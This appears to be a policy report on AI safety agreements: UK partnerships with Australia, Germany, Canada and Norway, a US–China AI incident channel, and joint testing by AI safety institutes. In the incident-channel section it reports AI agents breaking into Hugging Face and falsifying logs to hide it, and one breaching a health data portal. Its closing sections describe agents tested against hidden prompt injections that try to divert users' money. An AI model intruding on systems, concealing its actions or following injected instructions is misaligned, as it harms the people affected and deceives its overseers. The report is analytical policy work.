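In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech at the think tank RUSI on 28 April, Kendall (2026) used the term "middle powers" without defining it. She mentioned Germany, France, Canada, Japan, Australia and South Korea as countries that Britain was already working or talking with. All are wealthy democracies that depend heavily on other countries' AI. Kendall pointed out that five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI computing power, up from around 60% a year earlier. ARY News noted that all five are American.

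These countries have reason to want a partner like the UK institute (AISI), because their ministers need to know what a model such as Claude Mythos could do to their banks and hospitals, and they have few officials who can find out. Kendall told reporters that many countries wanted to "learn some of the lessons" from AISI's work. Britain wanted influence, and Kendall hoped to make it "an indispensable partner" by investing jointly with allies in parts of the AI industry where they have an advantage, and by working with them on resilience, including AI security. She insisted that none of this would weaken the relationship with the US.

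Canada had started making similar agreements before her speech. In February 2026, it signed a declaration with Germany on AI security, computing capacity and innovation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The same month, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, met his Norwegian counterpart at a summit in India, and the two issued the *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (Government of Canada, 2026).

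The American order of 12 June, which cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models, made the case for such agreements more urgent. Alexander Dobrindt, the German interior minister, responded that countries unable to help shape the technology could soon be "among the victims", according to DPA's *Minister* (2026). In July, Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argued that it made less and less sense for Britain to base its strategy only on closeness to the US.

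### How firm the wording is

The table shows the firmest and softest wording in the public accounts of the five agreements.

| Agreement | Date in 2026 | Firmest wording | Softest wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK–Australia | 25 May | "will work together" to track frontier AI | "open the door to" staff exchanges |
| UK–Germany | 30 June | "will share best practice" on evaluation | "engage with" each other's bodies |
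| Canada–Korea | 8 July (announced) | "will maintain regular consultations" | "explore opportunities" to develop tools |
| UK–Canada | 13 October | "establishing regular exchanges" on capabilities and risks | "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations |
| UK–Norway | 12 November | "committed to explore" | "exploring other opportunities" |

Even the firm verbs express only political commitments, but they make it easier to tell whether a government has kept its word. If it promised regular consultations and held none, it has plainly fallen short, but if it only promised to explore something, it can always claim to have done so.

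### UK and Canada: a renewal with softer promises on staff

The May 2024 partnership was more specific than its renewal about staff and computing. According to the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK on advancing artificial intelligence*, the two countries would "put measures in place" for secondments, in which staff work temporarily at the partner institute, and for sharing computing resources. AISI would also share its priority access to the UK's AI Research Resource, a public pool of computing power, for joint research with the Canadian institute. Canada had not yet announced the details of that institute, and the ministers planned to work towards a full memorandum.

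By October 2026 the two governments were only "exploring" staff exchanges, as the Cabinet Office put it. Its announcement doesn't mention shared computing or the planned memorandum on AI safety. Computing seems to have moved into separate agreements. In June 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told Parliament that a 2024 memorandum on computing had led to a supercomputing partnership in December 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Canada* (2026).

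In 2024 the governments promised to exchange information about their work on standards. Under the renewal, they plan to develop "interoperable standards" so that each can recognise appropriate security practices. A company that had shown in Canada that it protects its models properly might then not have to show it again in Britain. The governments will also identify subjects for future international standards.

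The agreements also add coordinated evaluations, though the governments have promised only to explore them. This could mean a joint test, or just that each institute tests a different part of the same model and they compare results. The UK and the US made a clearer promise in 2024, when they said they intended to run at least one joint test.

### Five Eyes channels for sensitive findings

In the most unusual part of the renewal, the two governments will share some information through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) have shared intelligence for decades and have secure systems and common rules for doing so.

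AI testers produce some results they can't safely publish or send by ordinary email. In 2024, for example, AISI kept its biology findings out of both joint reports with the US institute. If AISI found that a new model could guide someone through making a pathogen, it could now warn Canadian officials over a system built for secrets. The officials would need suitable security clearance, which some of the Canadian institute's researchers might not have.

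These channels protect information from outsiders, but AISI's contracts with developers still limit what it can share. The Cabinet Office's announcement leaves open whether Britain and Canada would send such reports only to each other or to all five governments.

The US has a smaller visible role than before. In 2024 the British and Canadian institutes planned a research programme with their American counterpart on "systemic AI safety", which means protecting the parts of society that use AI. The 2026 announcement doesn't mention the American centre, but if the reports go to all five members, the US will still receive them.

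In June 2026 the alliance's members jointly and publicly urged organisations to act on the growing cyber risks from AI. Of the countries in the 2026 agreements, Germany, Norway and South Korea are outside the alliance, so Britain would need other arrangements to send them secret findings.

### UK and Australia: an agreement with an unfinished institute

Narayan and Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for technology, signed a memorandum in Canberra on 25 May 2026. The governments plan to share information about new AI capabilities, do joint research on measuring and managing risks, and support the International Network of institutes.

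The two governments describe the same document differently. DSIT, the British technology department, stressed cyber-attacks and said the institutes "will work together". The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) says only that the countries "aim to" do so, and doesn't mention staff exchanges or cyber-attacks. Australia published the full text of its 2024 memorandum with Singapore but appears to have published only the overview of this one, so readers can't tell which description is closer to what the ministers signed.

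Australia's institute was "currently being established" at the time. The Australian Government's *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security* says it will monitor AI capabilities and risks, test for them and share what it learns. AISI could therefore expect few test results from Australia in the first months, but it could influence how the new institute works. Later joint tests will be much easier if an institute adopts British test software and methods at the start than if it has to convert its own.

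Australia had already helped found the International Network, and its industry department had joined a British-led research fund three months earlier. The agreement differs from the UK–US memorandum of 2024 mainly in its explicit support for the Network, which didn't exist when the British and Americans signed. The public accounts include no commitment to a joint test.

### UK and Germany: EU law limits what the partners can do

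On 8 June 2026, Germany decided to create an AI safety institute, and three weeks later it issued a joint statement with Britain. The statement, reproduced in the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, commits both countries to share best practice on evaluation, "align research priorities" and exchange expertise. It also refers to "novel collaboration between our teams" but does not specify what would be novel.

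The statement supports a science and technology partnership under the friendship treaty that the two countries signed in 2025. No public summary of the UK–US memorandum describes a similar link to a treaty. The treaty link gives officials a wider diplomatic relationship in which to raise problems, but it doesn't make the promises on AI safety binding.

Unlike the British agreement with Canada, the statement doesn't mention standards. Germany's EU membership may be part of the reason. Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, said the cooperation reflects the powers EU law gives to the AI Office. Germany is free to compare test methods with Britain, but it can't agree to AI model rules that conflict with EU law.

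Germany modelled its new AI safety institute on AISI, according to DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026). For now it is a "virtual" institution in Berlin that uses staff from the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency. This core team was operating by early August and had begun exchanges with British and French counterparts. The government formally announced the institute on 31 August. Its permanent legal form was still undecided.

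*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) argues that this structure has a problem. The institute won't regulate, but both of its parent authorities have enforcement powers, and the Federal Network Agency is central to how Germany applies the EU's AI law. A developer that shares an unreleased model might fear that the agency would use what it learns to ask the European Commission to act against the company. The paper therefore suggests that the institute share only general findings with the two authorities, not confidential details about a particular developer.

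How Germany resolves this matters to AISI because a developer might object to AISI sharing its confidential results with bodies tied to a regulator. The same concern applies to the French agencies.

### UK and Norway: safety beside computing and defence

The statement that Narayan signed in Oslo on 12 November covers much more than safety. AISI's work is one of six subjects in the full text, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. The first is computing infrastructure and new AI hardware, and the second is the joint development and testing of military AI. The others are international governance, research policy and the overlap between AI and technologies such as quantum computing.

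On safety, AISI and the Norwegian body AI Norway would share best practice on security, testing and evaluation, and exchange knowledge of what advanced AI can do. The two countries' national cyber security authorities would join any work concerning cyber-attacks.

Several items in the list begin with strong verbs, such as "accelerating" and "establishing", but the ministers only "committed to explore collaboration" in these "potential areas", which weakens every item. In the Canadian renewal, "establishing regular exchanges" follows "we will", so it is a promise to act.

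Norway and Britain also made all cooperation subject to "available resources", and their statement creates no rights or obligations in international or domestic law. It is the weakest of the five agreements on testing. The 2024 UK–US memorandum dealt only with AI safety, while the UK–Norway statement also covers energy-hungry data centres and weapons.

This could bring the testers useful contacts and computing power. It could also mean that ministers give them less attention than the commercial and military projects, as happened in the 2025 UK–US technology deal, which listed the institutes last among its eight items on AI.

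### Canada and South Korea: a partnership without London or Washington

The Canadian and South Korean institutes signed their own memorandum, which Canada announced on 8 July 2026. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding to advance AI* (2026), they will exchange information on risks, test methods, tools and evaluations. They will also support cross-border standards for evaluating frontier AI and consult each other regularly.

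The institutes will discuss synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or heavily changed, which was not a subject in the UK–US summary of 2024. They have promised only to "explore opportunities" to develop testing tools together. The announcement includes no joint tests or staff exchanges.

The memorandum shows that partnerships no longer all have to involve the two oldest institutes. Canada and South Korea had each already done a two-country test with Singapore, so both had some experience of cooperating. However, neither offers the other anything like AISI's access to unreleased American models. Myuhng-Joo Kim, who directs the South Korean institute, described it as a "sherpa" rather than a regulator, and the agreement mainly covers testing methods.

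### The Alignment Project: what joint money has paid for

Funding is a better test of commitment than the wording of an agreement, and most of these partnerships have no announced budget. The main exception is the Alignment Project, a research fund that AISI leads. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, including when the systems become very capable.

The fund started in July 2025 with over £15 million. The Government of Canada (2025) announced its participation on 30 July. Australia's industry department, OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, and the total rose to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, British public research funders and several philanthropic groups also contribute.

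The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first grants drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The organisers shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which came from eight countries. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients could also get computing power and advice from the institute's researchers. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

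Canada offered up to C$1 million for Canadian research through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). At about C$1.85 to the pound, this is roughly £540,000, or 2% of the fund, and about a tenth of what OpenAI gave. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four projects each received C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. Funding all four for a second year at the same rate would bring the total to C$1.32 million, more than Canada had offered.

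One of the four, led by Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, studies failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests, an evaluator who sends it ten thousand will probably see nothing wrong. Jiang plans to adapt statistical methods from other fields that deal with rare events. Better methods would help any institute, including one that can test only publicly available models.

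The fund is therefore less pooled than its total suggests, at least in Canada's case. By joining, the Canadians gained AISI's selection process, its advice and a place in a larger group of researchers. It is also unclear whether the arrangement will continue. In February 2026 the British government promised that a second round would open that summer, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. AISI still expects to offer other academic grants.

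### Do these countries only pool their lack of access?

A sceptic could argue that countries without leading developers have little to offer one another. If neither Canada nor South Korea can test an unreleased American model, a memorandum between them won't change that. None of the public accounts of the five agreements includes a promise to give a partner access to any model. Pralle and colleagues concede that, until Germany builds up its own institute, it will depend heavily on what foreign partners choose to share. When Britain did not have access to Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, AISI had no test results of its own on that model to share.

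The objection is correct about unreleased models, but it leaves out Britain's contribution. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, DeepMind gives AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. AISI's partners can learn from AISI's tests of these models, as far as the company's terms allow.

Access also matters less for models whose weights are public. AISI and the American centre tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and once Moonshot had released the weights, an institute in Ottawa or Seoul could run the same kind of test without permission. Kendall noted in April that powerful open models were "rapidly following the frontier". Testing these models is limited by computing power and skilled people, which partners can share.

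Expertise is the best reason for the agreements. AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a new institute can't quickly match that. Much of what they know is practical, such as how to tell whether a model failed a test because it lacks an ability or because the test was badly written. People usually learn this by working together, which makes secondments valuable. Yet some of the weakest wording in these agreements is about staff exchanges. Canada and Britain are exploring them, the Australian memorandum allows for them, and the announcement of the Canada–Korea memorandum doesn't mention them. If the partners want expertise above all, they most need to make firmer commitments to staff exchanges.

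Common standards could also help, because a developer can more easily ignore five different national tests than one that five governments accept. Running a single set of tests would also save the developer money. Canada has promised to work on standards with Britain and South Korea. So far these are only plans, and companies can choose whether to follow a standard unless a law or a large customer requires it.

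The case for joint bargaining is weaker. Several governments could refuse to let a developer sell to their public services unless their institutes can test its models before release. One country's market may be too small to matter to the company, but losing several would be harder to accept. None of the five agreements contains such a demand, and Germany would have to fit it within EU law. The demand would also fail if the US government, rather than the company, was blocking access. Solomon brought ministers from like-minded countries together on 18 September 2026 to discuss AI safety, so a forum for coordination exists, but there is no public sign that they made a joint demand for access.

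To bargain with Washington, these countries would need something the American AI industry finds hard to replace. South Korea has its semiconductor industry, and Norway has clean energy for data centres. This is one reason to put computing and hardware in the same agreement as safety testing, as Britain and Norway did. But Britain is far from indispensable in hardware. Even the success Kendall imagined in her speech was only a 5% share of the world market for AI chips in the early 2030s.

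## US and China: a safety channel between rivals

In September 2026 the US and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel to report AI incidents to each other. The allied governments described so far share test methods and sometimes results. But the US and China are competing to build the best models, and neither is likely to show the other an unreleased one, so their agreement covers warnings and general discussion. By early December there was no public sign that the channel was working or that the talks planned for November had taken place.

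### The talks of 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments would discuss AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six weeks after the UK and the US signed their memorandum. The Americans came mainly from the National Security Council and the State Department, and a Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese side, so the talks were between diplomats rather than people who test models. The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting instead of a joint statement. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. No second round under Biden is publicly known.

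The two presidents went a little further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The statement required little of either government, since neither had said it wanted to let a machine launch missiles, and it included no means of verification. It also left out the more likely uses of AI, such as detecting an attack or recommending a response, so a president with ten minutes to approve a machine's recommendation would still count as in control under the Lima wording.

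AI returned to the agenda when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' comments, refers to the "uncertain promise" of the channels announced there. Fudan University (2026) argued more hopefully that the visit had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two governments.

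### Two accounts of the September agreement

The first round of the new talks came shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington on 23 to 25 September. China's Commerce Ministry said the dialogue was part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, co-chaired it. This moved AI safety from the diplomats who handled it in 2024 to the officials who negotiate tariffs.

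After the visit each government published a list of results, in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The passages on AI match almost word for word, apart from a few differences:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
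| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | The leaders agreed to use it | Not mentioned |

Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" his new term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, saying only that it "respects the US side's wording". The wording probably makes no practical difference for now, because American agencies already use the new term for AI in general. It could matter later if officials have to decide whether the channel covers a fairly ordinary system, since the American term suggests only the most capable ones.

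The governments also want different things from the talks. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. At the White House, Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). A Chinese spokesman later presented the dialogue as a path towards global AI governance centred on the United Nations, Yeni Şafak reported in *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Trump had dismissed worldwide regulation the same month. An incident channel suits both governments because it doesn't require either to adopt the other's approach to regulation.

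### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange best practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September he had named other possible subjects, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to groups outside government.

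Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, but their meeting does not seem to have been the promised round of talks. United Daily News reported that the two sides had scheduled that round for 27 November, and on 24 November a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still said it was planned for November. Neither government appears to have announced that the round took place. Officials may have met quietly or postponed it.

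The Shenzhen meeting did produce a new understanding on military AI, known mainly from Bessent's account. He told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* shows that he limited this to "major" military actions in the same interview. The first version would bar a drone from choosing a target alone, but the second would probably allow it if a person had ordered the operation.

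As reported, Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in control of military AI covers much more than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but it is less well documented. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. Xinhua's account, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to stay under human control but doesn't mention military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

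### What an incident channel does

Two events from 2026 help explain why the governments want a channel. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites both as examples of the risk.

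Suppose the next such agent gets into a Shanghai hospital's network. Chinese investigators see an attack coming from American servers and may reasonably suspect an American intelligence agency. A channel could help in three steps.

1. **Notification.** The American government tells Beijing that an agent has escaped from a company's test, when it escaped and which systems it may have reached. The hospital can then disconnect the right machines sooner.
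2. **Clarification.** Chinese officials ask whether the agent is still running, whether it copied any data and whether the Americans can shut it down. The Americans answer, and correct their first message if it was wrong.
3. **Preventing a mistaken response.** With an explanation in hand, China's leaders have a reason to wait before they retaliate against something that nobody in Washington ordered.

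Either side can start the exchange. If the Americans haven't noticed the escape, China can ask about the intrusion first.

An incident channel deals with a fault that has already caused trouble, whereas a joint test like that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked for faults before release. The channel's users need an answer within hours, but they don't need access to the model or a shared view of how to test one.

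The two governments need some reason to believe each other, because a government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could also call it an accident. The Americans might have to prove their account by handing over logs of what the agent did. Those logs could reveal how capable the model is and how its developer runs tests, which a rival would like to know. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

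A government also can't report an incident it hasn't heard about. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack dates it to 11–13 July, but the company didn't find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, Beijing could have spent a week drawing its own conclusions about who was responsible.

### The Moscow–Washington hotline

The best-documented precedent is the direct link between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the US and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum that set up a line for written messages, with each side writing in its own language. An annex specified the cable route, a back-up radio circuit and the equipment at each end, and each government agreed to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. All of these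 details were public from the start, whereas the text on the 2026 channel is one sentence long.

Washington and Moscow first made serious use of the hotline in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast, and President Lyndon Johnson sent carrier aircraft there. Soviet commanders could have taken them for an American strike on Egypt, a Soviet ally, so Johnson used the hotline to say that the aircraft were only going to investigate. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president. The US State Department has since published the messages.

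That exchange is close to what an AI channel is for. Two days later, however, Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel didn't stop its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved the American fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

Johnson knew where his aircraft were going because he had sent them. The AI case is harder in this respect because the government depends for information on the company that owns the AI agent, and the company may not know where the agent is.

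### The case for the channel and the doubts about it

Supporters mostly expect modest benefits. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the channel would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyber-attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She argues that both countries' leaders should be told quickly about any incident affecting the systems that control nuclear weapons. She expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a small agreement could support later ones. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the realistic aim is for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

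Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, values the September arrangements because they might outlast the personal relationship between Trump and Xi, though he was speaking about working-level contacts and crisis management in general (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The two militaries also plan a memorandum on crisis communication, which would suit an incident involving military systems better than a channel run by trade officials.

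Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is more doubtful. He thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. The US leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes each side wary of any cooperation that might help the other. McGuire still sees some value in talks as a way to build confidence.

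The record of earlier US–China hotlines is discouraging. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia policy, said in 2021 that when the Americans had used one, it rang for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry refused a call from the US defence secretary. In both cases the equipment worked, but the Chinese side chose not to answer or had nobody there with the authority to do so. The usual explanation is that Beijing withholds contact when it is displeased, while Washington considers contact most necessary at those moments. An AI channel would face the same problem, and having staff who can reply without waiting for the top leadership would help more than a better line.

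The link to trade adds another risk. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry said this violated the leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. China then chose to keep the trade truce for now. If the truce fails, the AI talks could stop too, much as a trade dispute froze the UK–US technology deal in 2025.

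### Staff, thresholds and use

Neither government has said who will answer the messages. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about staffing or what happens after an alert. Bessent leads for the US, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but a Treasury secretary can't monitor the channel himself. Triolo thinks it would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps from existing safety institutes. On the American side, that would point to CAISI.

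What counts as an incident is equally unclear. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the September announcement gave no starting date, no list of incidents that would justify a message and no indication of what each side would disclose. Triolo suggests that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He says that before the governments can apply any threshold, each needs a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents. The US took a step towards this with its October instruction to developers.

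The reporting threshold will be hard to set. If it is low, officials will receive reports of minor intrusions every week and may stop reading them carefully. If it is high, a company and its government can persuade themselves that an embarrassing escape doesn't qualify.

There is no public report that either government has used the channel. It may not have existed yet on 10 November, when Bessent still described it in a speech as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Outsiders might not learn of its first use for a long time, since a government that has privately admitted to an accident has little reason to announce it.

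## The international network: joint tests by many institutes

Most of the governments that have made AI safety agreements with the UK also work together in a larger group, founded as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed in 2025. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Germany belongs only through the EU, and Norway and China are not members. The members ran three joint testing exercises in 2024 and 2025, and in July 2026 they published their first guidance on testing AI models.

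### The launch in San Francisco

The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the Network's first meeting on 20 November 2024, and the US institute became the first chair. In the mission statement, quoted in part in NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, the members promised to work towards "a common technical understanding of AI safety risks and mitigations". They chose four areas of work: safety research, best practice in testing, common ways of interpreting tests, and global inclusion and information sharing. The launch summary includes no promise to share access to unreleased models.

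Governments and foundations also announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. The total seems to count only one year of South Korea's contribution, which was $1.8 million a year for four years.

The members also agreed that risk assessments should be transparent and reproducible, among other things. Their first joint test, finished just before the meeting, had shown how hard it can be to reproduce even a score in school mathematics.

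### Why three institutes got different scores for one model

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the institutes wanted to practise testing together and did not expect new findings about the model. They used three public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. GSM8K contains mathematics word problems for schoolchildren. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text can't answer, to see whether a model makes up an answer. MMMLU covers 14 languages.

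The members knew that the first two tests were probably already too easy to distinguish between good models. The scores are now only of historical interest, but the reasons they differed still matter.

| Institute | Mathematics, first score | Mathematics, after correction | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5% |
| UK | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| US | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7% |

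On the mathematics test, all three teams gave the same model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step. The Singaporean team's first score was still 6.5 percentage points lower than the American team's.

For example, suppose the correct answer to a problem is 1,250. The model writes out its reasoning and then its answer. The testing software stops the model if its text reaches a set length, then looks for the final answer and compares it with the correct one. If the limit is too short, the software may cut the model off before it writes 1,250. If the model finishes but writes "$1,250.00", strict software may not recognise the number. In both cases, the software marks the answer wrong even though the model has solved the problem.

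The three teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that differences in the length limits and in how the software extracted answers had caused the gap. After they corrected these differences, the Singaporean score was within 0.2 points of the American one. The UK score stayed 1.6 points below the American score, which is more than the margins of error of those two scores combined. The British team apparently had not used the eight examples that the other two teams both used, which may explain part of the difference.

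The gap in reading comprehension was larger, but no team had made a mistake. The US team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions, and only the Singaporeans included examples. Using the same prompt would probably have removed most of the gap, but the teams would first have had to decide what to measure. The American score better reflects what a skilled user can get from the model, while the British score is closer to what a casual user would get.

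The teams suggested reporting a range of scores across different prompts. They also discussed preregistration, in which testers write down their methods before seeing any results. Preregistration would have exposed the different prompts at the start, but it might not have caught the software fault, which the teams found only by comparing results and reading transcripts.

Only the US team ran the test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had given it worked examples in English for every language, so part of the gap may have come from the test. The members concluded that they needed native speakers to help design such tests.

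### The multilingual exercise of early 2025

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, to find out whether test results change with the language used. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) appeared on 10 February 2025, during the Paris summit. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Baek and colleagues (2026) later described the exercise as a test of how well safeguards work across languages and cultures. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), which does not list the US, the chair of the launch, as a participant.

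The models only had to respond to prompts, not use tools. Both people and an AI model graded the responses, and in the best cases about 99% were judged safe. The models did worst against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. These results come from a comparison in the report on the next exercise, by UK AISI and its partners.

Grading caused the most trouble. The reviewers had detailed guides and discussed the criteria at length, but they still disagreed about some responses, even within a single language. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes concluded that members should fix the grading criteria in advance and run joint tests on common software. The participants also asked that human graders not see the AI grader's verdicts, so that they wouldn't simply follow them, and the organisers made this change in the next exercise.

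### AI agents that handle money and private data

The third exercise, on AI agents, was the largest the Network had run. All members except the US took part. The members published first results in July 2025, when they met in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu.

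The testers gave two agents 156 tasks in each language. Model A was a large model with closed weights, and Model B was a smaller open one. The agents could use simulated tools, such as email or banking services. The tasks involved three situations, each with its own definition of a pass:

- **A user asks for something harmful**, such as a fake passport. The agent passes only if it refuses outright.
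- **A user makes a harmless request, but a file or website contains a hidden harmful instruction**, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passes if it doesn't follow the hidden instruction, but fails if it refuses the harmless request.
- **A user makes a harmless request that is vague or carries a risk the user hasn't noticed.** For example, one of the tweets that the user wants to post contains a password. The agent passes if it leaves the password out or asks what to do.

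On average, Model A passed 46% of the tasks and Model B 23%. Model A's pass rate ranged from about 33% to 57% depending on the language, and Model B's from 14% to 35%. These rates were far lower than in the multilingual exercise, but the comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different.

Model B didn't necessarily do something harmful in the other 77% of cases, because the pass rate measures competence as well as safety. An agent that couldn't work a tool also failed a harmless task, and this happened in about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. The French team recommended reporting the three situations separately, because a pass means something different in each.

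Incompetence can also make a model look safer than it is. On tasks involving sensitive information, Model B's pass rate was eight points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team, which ran the Farsi tests, found that the agents often completed a harmful task in English but only part of it in Farsi, because they couldn't operate the translated tools. The team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved.

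### What translation and grading do to a score

Translating the tools was harder than translating the tasks, because the two have to match. If a task gives a customer's name in Hindi but the simulated bank stores it in English, the agent can't find the customer and may fail for a reason unrelated to safety. In one Hindi task, the agent itself translated names into English and failed as a result. Most teams started with machine translation and had native speakers correct it, but they couldn't test every translated tool.

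Some teams also adapted the content. In the Hindi version, testers replaced M-Pesa, the mobile payment service in the Kenyan tasks, with Airtel Money. This makes the test more realistic for Indian users but means the two versions aren't identical.

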